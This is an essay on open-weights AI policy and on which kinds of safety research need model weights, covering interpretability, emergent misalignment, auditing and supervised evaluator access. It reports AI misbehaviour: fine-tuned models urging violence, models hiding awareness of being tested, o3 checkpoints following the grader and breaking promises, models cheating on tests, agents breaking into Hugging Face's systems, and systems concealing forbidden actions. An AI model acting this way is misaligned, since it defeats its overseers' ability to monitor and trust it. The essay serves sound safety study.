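Anthropic is the best-known company to argue for limits, but it opposes a general ban. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military domination or repression, a danger that has little to do with whether anyone publishes model weights. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models won't reliably follow human intentions. He thinks that open weights may make these dangers worse, but that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't reduce them, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

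Amodei wants governments to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, stop large-scale distillation of American models and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, and exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wants to use the results to determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. The testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He considers this possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-designed biological weapons.

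He doesn't say exactly what should happen to a model that fails, and the answer matters a great deal to open developers. Seger and colleagues want testers to examine how people might modify a model after release, including by removing its safeguards. A closed model with a dangerous ability behind a good filter could then pass, while an open model with the same ability might fail. Applying the same rule to both could therefore stop many more open models than closed ones. The rule would not be neutral in practice, though the difference would be justified if the extra risk is real.

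Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer must show that a model is safe enough for each degree of openness. Most models could remain freely downloadable. A model that exceeded a risk threshold but was valuable to science might be downloadable only by approved researchers, as the UK Biobank's medical data is. Other researchers could work in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment for experimenting with a model without obtaining a copy of its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

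Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as biology, but this could be difficult. When the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation each studied biological risks in 2025, they agreed that AI couldn't yet create biological threats unaided, but RAND was much more worried about what was coming. The National Academies had concentrated on specialised biological tools, and RAND on general language models. Downloads for approved researchers have another weakness, because one dishonest or careless recipient can make the model public, as happened with Meta's first Llama model.

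All these proposals require governments or developers to act before a disaster. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may not work and may be hard to change, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. Alexander thinks widespread access to powerful open models probably can't last, but he advises people worried about AI not to campaign against that access now. In his view, the public resents even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then demands drastic action once something happens. He therefore thinks campaigners should save their influence for dangers whose first warning would come too late, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can take control.

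Alexander doesn't think crimes committed with open models are in that category. Hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would act long before the internet collapsed. On Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by people other than governments, the median number of deaths is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he thinks governments would impose a ban after a single AI-assisted attack that killed two people. He admits that this sounds callous. He also values open models because they would let people own their AI rather than depend on a company's permission, and he thinks supporters of open models deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

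He names the strongest counterargument himself, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that no small attack may come in time to serve as a warning. Suppose that serious attempts happen at random, once every five years on average, and that AI takes two years to get from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of no attempt in those two years is

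e^(−2/5) ≈ 67%.

Alexander replies that AI will probably also make attempts more frequent, and that major hacking incidents would alert governments anyway. Both points are plausible, but a wave of hacking might lead to rules about hacking that do little to reduce biological risks. A ban after the first attack couldn't recall the model the attacker used, or any other open model already released. His approach works only if those models are much less dangerous than the ones a ban would prevent.

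He also relies on closed models staying about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn everyone else and prepare defences. According to Özcan and colleagues, the research group Epoch AI put the lead at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task, but expected it to shrink rapidly.

### Protection from competition

Closed laboratories would gain from new rules that made it harder for open models to compete. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of *regulatory capture*, in which established companies get rules that protect them from rivals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that after Anthropic declined to sign the industry letter of July 2026, Sacks and others accused it of using safety to defend its business.

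Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) argues that the company would ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, thinks open models could become as basic to software as Linux, and that American restrictions would only ensure that the world builds on foreign ones. He also finds it hypocritical of Anthropic to complain about distillation after having to pay authors a large settlement for downloading pirated books.

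Amodei answers that banning Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He points out that the tests he wants would also apply to closed models, including Anthropic's own. OpenAI, which faced similar suspicions, told Axios that China's progress showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly and was not an argument against openness.

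These answers are more convincing for some of Anthropic's proposals than for others. Limits on distillation would directly protect its products, and they would hold back harmless open models along with dangerous ones. Mandatory testing follows much more closely from the argument about irreversible harm, and it would also burden Anthropic. According to Axios, the company endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that failed to comply, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those terms. But large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones, so the exemption threshold would largely determine whether the rule protected established companies.

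Even if the closed laboratories' motives were good, limits on open release would leave the most capable AI under the control of a few companies. Seger and colleagues take this objection seriously but doubt that publishing weights would solve the problem. People who download a model can adapt it and keep the profits, but they still can't afford to train the next one, and they have little influence over the company that can. That company may become more powerful, because it can build other people's improvements into its own products. Seger and colleagues also argue that the public can benefit from a dangerous system without everyone having a copy. For example, a supervised laboratory could take a system that can design both medicines and poisons, use it to develop medicines, and make those widely available.

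Seger and colleagues suggest giving the public more control through citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards and regulation by democratic governments. These could influence what a laboratory builds, which downloading a model can't do. But most are still proposals or small trials, whereas someone with a copy of the weights controls that model immediately and can keep that control even if the company or the government changes its mind. They also want open-source developers and civil society to help write any new rules, so that the AI industry can't write them for itself.

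## Which safety research needs the weights

Limits on releasing the most capable models would affect safety researchers too, some more than others. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Finding out why usually means looking inside the model or training it further, and a researcher normally needs the weights to do either.

### What researchers do with open models

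Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, looked for evidence of how much open weights matter in practice. They are the CSET researchers who found that seven of eight kinds of use wholly or mostly require the weights. They picked eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and searched for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. For each family they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers, 557 in all. In 258 of these, the researchers had used a model in a way that required its weights. (Some papers came up under more than one family, so there were 242 different ones.)

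| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Partly |
| Examining a model's internals | 27% | Barely |
| Compressing a model so that it runs on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Other modifications, such as editing single layers | 16% | No |
| Continued training on large general datasets | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing models on different hardware | 1% | No |
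| Prompting | Not counted | Yes |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. For comparison, the team reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3. The 129 that used one of these models all prompted it, and none fine-tuned it. In a separate search, the team found eight papers that fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, which brought the comparison set to 137.

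In June 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted up to 512 megabytes of training data unless a customer asked for more. Users could choose among only three training methods and adjust a few settings. The service reported the model's error and accuracy during training, but not what had changed inside the model. OpenAI had halved the data limit while the study was under way, so researchers planning a long project couldn't rely on the terms staying the same.

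The contrast between open and closed models partly reflects how CSET chose the papers. It left out those that only prompted an open model, so we can't tell from its figures what share of open-model research could have used a closed model instead. The figure of 258 out of 557 isn't that share either, since many of the other papers only mentioned a model in passing. The results for closed models are more informative, because CSET did not restrict that set to a particular kind of use.

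Selecting papers by citations also favours older work. The study covers papers up to 2024 on models released by April of that year, before reasoning models and before most new derivatives came from Qwen. It also covers research of every kind. Of the 174 papers that fine-tuned a model, 149 trained it on new data, often to improve its performance in chemistry or Chinese. Some of the papers concern safety, but Miller and colleagues don't say how many. One team in Singapore edited a few layers of Llama 2 and Mistral to make them harder to trick, and another team designed images that controlled a model's output more than 80% of the time.

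### How much safety research is at stake

The three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, give a rough idea of how much machine learning research is about AI safety. They accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and the middle of 2026. A language model that read every title and abstract classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS.

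The table lists the largest subjects. The last column is a judgement about what access typical work in each subject needs, because the count did not record this for each paper.

| Subject | Papers | Access that most of the work needs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Weights |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 | Weights, or a fine-tuning API for some methods |
| Robustness to adversarial inputs | 298 | An API to test attacks, weights to calculate them |
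| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 286 | Usually an API |
| Safeguards | 199 | An API for filters, weights for trained-in refusals |
| Supervising models on tasks people can't easily check | 164 | Varies |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | Usually an API |
| Monitoring | 53 | An API for outputs, weights for internal activity |

The first two subjects account for 1,114 papers, or 48%. Most of these papers can't have used the weights of a leading closed model. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even if no paper involved two of these companies, that is only about a tenth of the safety papers, though the search probably missed some affiliations.

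These counts leave out preprints, blog posts and the companies' own reports, where a good deal of safety research appears. They also don't measure importance. Only nine papers study how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers, though several laboratories take that research seriously. Still, a rule that left outside researchers without capable open models would disrupt roughly half of the safety work at these conferences.

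### Testing what a model does

Behavioural evaluation means giving a model inputs and studying its responses, for example to see whether it refuses dangerous requests or flatters its users. It depends less on weights than any other kind of safety research. But in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) say that even for this work, closed models are suitable only in principle.

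Researchers need the weights partly because a provider can change a model at any time. When researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers in March and June 2023, the scores differed by up to 60%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later noted that the test contained only primes, and that GPT-4 had mostly switched from calling every number prime to calling every number composite. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

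Outsiders also can't tell which part of a product they are testing. Besides the language model, a chatbot may include hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If the chatbot refuses a question about poisons, the refusal could come from the model or from a filter in front of it. The difference matters for safety because a filter may fail or be switched off.

The third problem is that a model's text shows only the answer it produced. Suppose a story says that Marissa forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model's text fits the physical world, a researcher can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is the most probable word. Some APIs return a few of the highest probabilities, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that returns the probability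 of a word the researcher picks.

With the weights, a researcher can run a fixed version of the model without the surrounding product and see the probability it assigns to every possible next token. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise scientists to use an open-weight model whenever they can. They make exceptions for studies of how widely used products affect people, and for existence proofs, which need only one example to show that something can happen. Much safety testing falls under these exceptions. If a tester gets a popular chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, the company has a problem even if nobody can reproduce the answer next month. The researchers' advice is better suited to general claims about how language models work than to checks on a particular product.

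### One question at each level of access

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a chatbot agrees. If the model internally represented the statement as false, its agreement would point to flattery rather than ignorance, and the two call for different remedies.

Through a chat window, a researcher can ask the model for Australia's capital again without mentioning Sydney. If it answers Canberra, it must have learned the fact. But that answer doesn't show whether the fact played any part in the model's computation when it agreed with the user that the capital was Sydney.

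An API that returns probabilities might show that the model gave "yes" 60% and "no" 40%. That split could come from weak knowledge of geography or from a conflict between the fact and the user's opinion. With a fine-tuning API, the researcher could train the model to contradict users more often and ask the question again. But the training changes the model, so the new answers are poor evidence about what happened inside the original.

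Someone with the weights can record the model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute as it reads. The usual method is to collect activations for thousands of statements known to be true or false and train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts which is which:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and the training sets w₁ to wₙ and b. Suppose there are only two activations and the probe has learned w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = −0.5. If the Sydney statement produces activations of 0.2 and 0.9, then

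s = 2 × 0.2 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1,

which gives a 27% probability that the statement is true. The model has agreed with the user, but its activations look more like those for false statements.

This isn't proof, because the probe may have picked up something that tends to accompany truth, such as how often people repeat a claim. To check, researchers can test the probe on new subjects and on sentences containing "not". They can also change the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the model starts to treat false statements as true. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran these tests on Meta's Llama models in 2023 and found that the larger ones represented truth in a simple, consistent way.

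Even full access to a model's weights won't show where a false belief came from. To trace it, a researcher would need the training data, to see how often Sydney appears as Australia's capital, and earlier checkpoints, to see when the model learned the error.

Anthropic researchers investigated a similar question in one of the company's own closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported preliminary results in *Circuits Updates* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They gave the model 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Guessing would produce about the same score, so the outputs alone couldn't show whether the model had lost track of the right answers or was withholding them. The team found a feature linked to refusal that drew attention away from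 the correct option. Turning down that feature raised accuracy to 93%, which means the model could still work out most of the answers. An outsider with only API access could have written the questions and measured the drop, but couldn't have found or changed the feature.

### Gemma Scope

A single activation rarely has one meaning, which is why finding features like this takes a special tool, the *sparse autoencoder*. Its encoder multiplies a layer's activations by a large table of learned numbers and sets every result below a threshold to zero, so that only a few features remain active. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from those few. Training minimises

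(reconstruction error)² + λ × (number of active features),

where λ sets how heavily each extra feature counts. With λ at 0.01, rebuilding the activations from 50 features with a squared error of 2 costs 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, while using 200 features to cut the squared error to 1 costs 1 + 2 = 3. The training therefore prefers the shorter description, even though it is less exact. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and try to work out what it stands for.

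Google DeepMind's tools for Gemma 2 are sparse autoencoders. According to Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the main release has more than 400 of them, with over 30 million features in total. The team had to store the activations it trained on. In the version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, each layer's output has 3,584 numbers per token, and at four bytes each, 8 billion tokens come to

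8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 terabytes

for a single place in the network. The whole project took up about 20 pebibytes of disk space (a pebibyte is about 1,126 terabytes) and over 20% as much computing as the training of GPT-3. No university group could easily have paid for that. Outsiders gained a microscope because a company with a closed flagship model opened a smaller model and also covered the cost of the tools.

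In 2024 Javier Ferrando and colleagues, two of them from Google DeepMind, looked for features in Gemma 2 that distinguished people, films, cities and songs the model could recall facts about from ones it couldn't. By changing these features, they could make the model decline questions it was able to answer, or invent facts when it would normally have said it didn't know. This is direct evidence that the model has some internal record of what it lacks information about, and that it can hallucinate when that record is wrong.

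Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the tools to every size of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion weights, and required about 110 petabytes of storage. Later work builds on it, including *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which examines what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

The Google DeepMind team, which has built sparse autoencoders, had reported poor results with them on practical tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that over the previous year the team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It now prefers to work on specific safety problems and measure its progress on them.

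### How traits arise in training

To find out why a model has a trait, researchers would ideally change one thing in its training and run the training again. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pythia* with EleutherAI's series of research models. They took checkpoints from models of four sizes, saved when 7% of the training data remained, and repeated the rest of the training on the same text with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones.

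At every size, the retrained models made fewer stereotypical choices on a test of whether a model links occupations to the stereotypical sex. The largest, with 6.9 billion weights, became biased in the opposite direction, and its general language ability hardly suffered. Nothing else differed, so the pronouns must have caused the change. The experiment required the checkpoints, the data, the order of the data and the training code, and could not have been done with the final weights alone.

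The team also asked whether models are more likely to memorise text seen late in training. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages were spread evenly through the training data, so a developer can't protect private information by moving it to the beginning. Biderman and colleagues suggest putting sensitive text there anyway, so that the developer can find out early whether the model is memorising it.

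*Unlearning* is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. It is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or the model has just stopped showing it. In 2024 Jakub Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous abilities that a leading unlearning method seemed to have removed. Only people who can change the weights can run this kind of check.

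Another approach is to filter dangerous material out of the data before training begins, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did with text on biological threats. Researchers who study filtering have to train new models from scratch, so existing weights help them little. They depend much more on public datasets, public training code and a large computing budget. This research would lose little if companies stopped releasing weights, but a lot if companies and non-profits stopped sharing data.

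### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, most of them outside the large AI companies, reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws had an unexpected effect. The model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were harmful. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

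Betley's team discovered the effect through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, without access to GPT-4o's weights, so at least one prominent safety finding did not require open weights. But the API didn't let the team see what had changed inside the model, and other groups used open models to study how general the effect was and what caused it.

The GPT-4o result proved less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it and then tested 12 open models with between 8 billion and 671 billion weights. They ran the training several times and evaluated more than a million answers. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned consistently, and larger models were more susceptible. In a second test with medical data, stopping the training earlier would have avoided the problem in 67% of cases.

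*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Dickson, which found that fine-tuned open models gave misaligned answers well under 1% of the time. That was still about ten times the rate before fine-tuning. Dickson found no reliable link between misalignment and model size. He also found some misalignment in the control models, which were trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes and were expected to stay at their original rate.

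Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. Most studies copied the original test, which uses few questions and reports a single rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. They excluded questions on the subject of the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice will obviously give more of it.

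One study found that two models can misbehave at nearly the same overall rate but in quite different ways, which a single score hides. The researchers trained each combination only once, so chance may account for some of the differences. But a comparison like this needs many models trained in exactly the same way, and no set of commercial APIs currently allows that.

Open models have also helped to explain the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations that test questions produced before any narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from them how misaligned the answers would be afterwards. Part of a model's susceptibility therefore seems to be present before fine-tuning. Changing what a model learns early on may not be enough to remove it. Tice and colleagues, cited in the *Persona Subspace* paper, trained models on four different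 mixtures of data, and all four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers looked inside GPT-4o and found one of the leading explanations for the misalignment: the narrow training had strengthened features resembling a villainous character. At about the same time, Anna Soligo and colleagues found a single direction in the activations of an open Qwen model that had much the same effect, and removing it greatly reduced the misalignment. Outsiders with open weights therefore kept pace with a company that had the original model, and anyone can check their result.

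### Auditing and results from closed laboratories

In an audit, researchers search a model for problems that nobody specified in advance. They may start by talking to the model, but when it behaves oddly they want to know what happened inside it. For the most capable models, usually only the developer's staff can investigate that.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used before it released Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model translates a set of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations match the originals, so the description has to contain real information. The method found cases in which Claude's activations indicated that it was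 being tested but its written answers didn't mention it, so an outsider who saw only the answers would have had no sign of this.

This kind of access is becoming more important. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team was moving from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to establish why. Anthropic already monitors its models with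 tools that read their activations, though Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

These examples count against the idea that safety research depends on open release, because closed laboratories did influential work on models that nobody else could examine. They also strengthen the argument for some form of access to weights. If researchers learn less each year from a model's outputs, people who have only an API will fall further behind those who can inspect activations, whether or not the weights are public.

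Closed laboratories often share their methods. Anthropic released the code for its autoencoders together with trained versions for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved another Anthropic technique, which reads out the concepts a model is using partway through its computation. Their online demonstration runs on an open Qwen model with 27 billion weights. Anthropic releases no model weights, so it relies on other companies' open models when it wants outsiders to test its methods.

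### Small models and missing data

Results from open models may not apply to the strongest closed ones. Most of the models in the CSET study had between 7 billion and 70 billion weights, partly because researchers could run them on one or a few graphics chips. Some traits appear only in larger models. At 45% of the way through training, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to answer questions more accurately when the relevant terms were common in the data. Smaller models hardly showed this effect. If Schreiber and Goldstein are right about the effect of model size, a group that studied emergent misalignment only in small models might have concluded that it barely existed.

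Larger open models reduce this problem. Schreiber and Goldstein's largest model had 671 billion weights, and Meta's Muse Spark Open is larger still. Few academics own the hardware to run such models, but *Deep Inference Fabric* services in the United States and Europe let researchers read and manipulate the internal states of widely used open models remotely for free. But models also differ in ways other than size. A closed model may have had months of additional training that no open model has had, and that training could create new problems. How well a finding carries over to a closed model has to be tested case by case, and only that model's developer can run most of the tests.

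Missing training data is often a worse obstacle than size. A model that does well on a safety test may have learned to behave safely or may have seen the test questions in training, and researchers can rarely tell which from the weights alone. None of the eight model families in the CSET study came with its training data. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are only sometimes enough for research on a model's internal mechanisms, and they recommend fully open models such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM.

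However, those models are far from the frontier. The largest OLMo 3 model has about a twenty-fifth as many weights as Muse Spark Open. Researchers who want to trace a trait to its source must generally work with a model that few people use, because they can only guess at the training history of models similar to the widely used ones.

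## Whether supervised access to closed models can replace open weights

A developer can let outsiders study its strongest models without publishing them. Until recently most outsiders got little more than an account, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to bring independent evaluators into their offices. If these arrangements worked well for enough people, limits on releasing the most capable models would hinder safety research much less.

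### What a developer can grant

| Form of access | Research it allows | Who decides | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free API credits | Testing behaviour on a larger scale | The developer chooses among applicants | The researcher, within the terms of service |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Studying how further training changes behaviour | The developer sets the methods and screens the data | The researcher, within the terms of service |
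| Remote access to activations | Probes and other interpretability work | The developer approves people or programs | Depends on the agreement |
| Secure on-site work | Almost any experiment, on the developer's computers | The developer approves people and projects | The researcher, usually after a check for confidential information |
| Embedded assessment | Examining training, internal tests and company records as well as models | The developer and the assessor negotiate | The assessor, subject to redactions and sometimes delays |

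OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give researchers free API credits, and OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000. The credits help students who couldn't otherwise afford a large experiment, but they buy the same service that paying customers get. Fine-tuning through an API lets researchers do more, and it was enough to discover emergent misalignment. However, the developer can reject training data that breaks its rules, and a researcher who wants to create a deceptive model to study may need such data.

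The Deep Inference Fabric services already provide remote access to the activations of open models, and the same is technically possible for closed ones. A researcher would send a program to the developer, who would run it alongside the model and return the results. No leading developer is known to offer this as a general service. One reason is that a model's internal numbers can reveal part of the model. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a large table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the lists of scores can vary in only d independent ways. Someone who collects more than d lists of scores can therefore work out d, and then most of the table. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20, using only what the API returned. The rest of each model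 stayed secret, but OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

Working on the developer's premises reduces this risk. The US Census Bureau similarly lets approved researchers analyse confidential records in secure rooms, and officials check the results for private information before the researchers can take them away. An AI company that checked results this way would have a conflict of interest that the Census Bureau mostly avoids, because the research might reflect badly on the company's product.

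### Why querying a model makes a weak audit

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that nobody can audit a model properly just by sending it prompts. One problem is that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the prompts people might use. Suppose a model answers a fraction r of ordinary requests dangerously. The chance that an auditor sends 3,000 such requests without seeing a dangerous answer is

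(1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰.

If r is 0.1%, this comes to about 5%. A clean result therefore can't rule out much lower rates. If a service handles 100 million requests a day, one dangerous answer in 10,000 would mean 10,000 dangerous answers a day. People who deliberately search for weak spots would find more.

Auditors can search for attacks much more efficiently with the weights than through an API. Suppose they want to find 20 tokens that make a model obey a forbidden request when added to the prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 2 million ways (20 × 100,000) to replace one of the 20. Through an API, the auditors would have to try these replacements one at a time. With the weights, a single backward pass estimates how much each replacement would help, so they need to test only the few hundred most promising.

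Casper and colleagues add that a model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable, and that an auditor who can't locate a fault can offer little help in fixing it. They also want auditors to see what they call "outside-the-box" information, such as documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. But they think special APIs, secure sites and contracts could give auditors most of what they need without developers having to publish their weights.

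The timing of an audit also matters. OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but external testers have often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do serious harm while its developer is using it internally, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development.

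### A result that needed inside access

Apollo and OpenAI published a good example of what outsiders can learn from a model still in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its developers intend or whatever the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards. The two kinds of model act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

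To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a company leadership that preferred honesty, and the second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. If the model followed its leadership's preferences, the second copy would break the promise more often, and if it followed the grader's, the first copy would.

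The researchers could have described the grader in the prompt, but they worried that a capable model would disbelieve the description or recognise that it was being tested. They used two copies of the model because documents about honesty can make a model more honest whatever they say about the grader. Comparing the copies removes much of that effect.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
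|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the training run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the training run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The team also tested harmless preferences, such as one way of writing a loop over another. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. Their choices changed less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the company. This makes it less likely that the later models had simply become more responsive to instructions in general.

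Outsiders could not have run the o3 experiments, because the experiments required checkpoints that OpenAI has never released, and its public API offers only finished models. The checkpoints came from a training run that included no safety training, so the results don't show how the o3 that customers used would have behaved. OpenAI employees were among the authors, so the study is better described as joint research than as an independent audit.

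Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and to a version of it that had learned to cheat on tests. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version. Because the model is open, anyone with enough computing power can try to repeat this part of the work, which makes the findings on the closed model more credible.

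### METR's work at Anthropic

AI companies have given METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, several kinds of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the reasoning these models write before they answer. METR could publish a company's private information only with that company's approval.

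METR had much less information when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

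The October reviewers could therefore establish that Anthropic's written case was weak and that the private evidence made part of it look worse. They could not determine whether the models were aligned, because they could not check the report against the models or the company's records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

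Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic gave up its veto over their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

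The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment. Published weights would not have shown how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, because most of the evidence was about the company rather than any one model.

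METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

But readers can't check much of the work. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, because it contained details that might speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant. Outside experts might have read it differently, so their views would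 have been especially useful.

A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In the company's reply of 4 December, White (2026) declined to provide the unredacted report, accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called the decision a trade-off. As with GPT-4, there are both safety and commercial motives for secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell whether each redaction was necessary.

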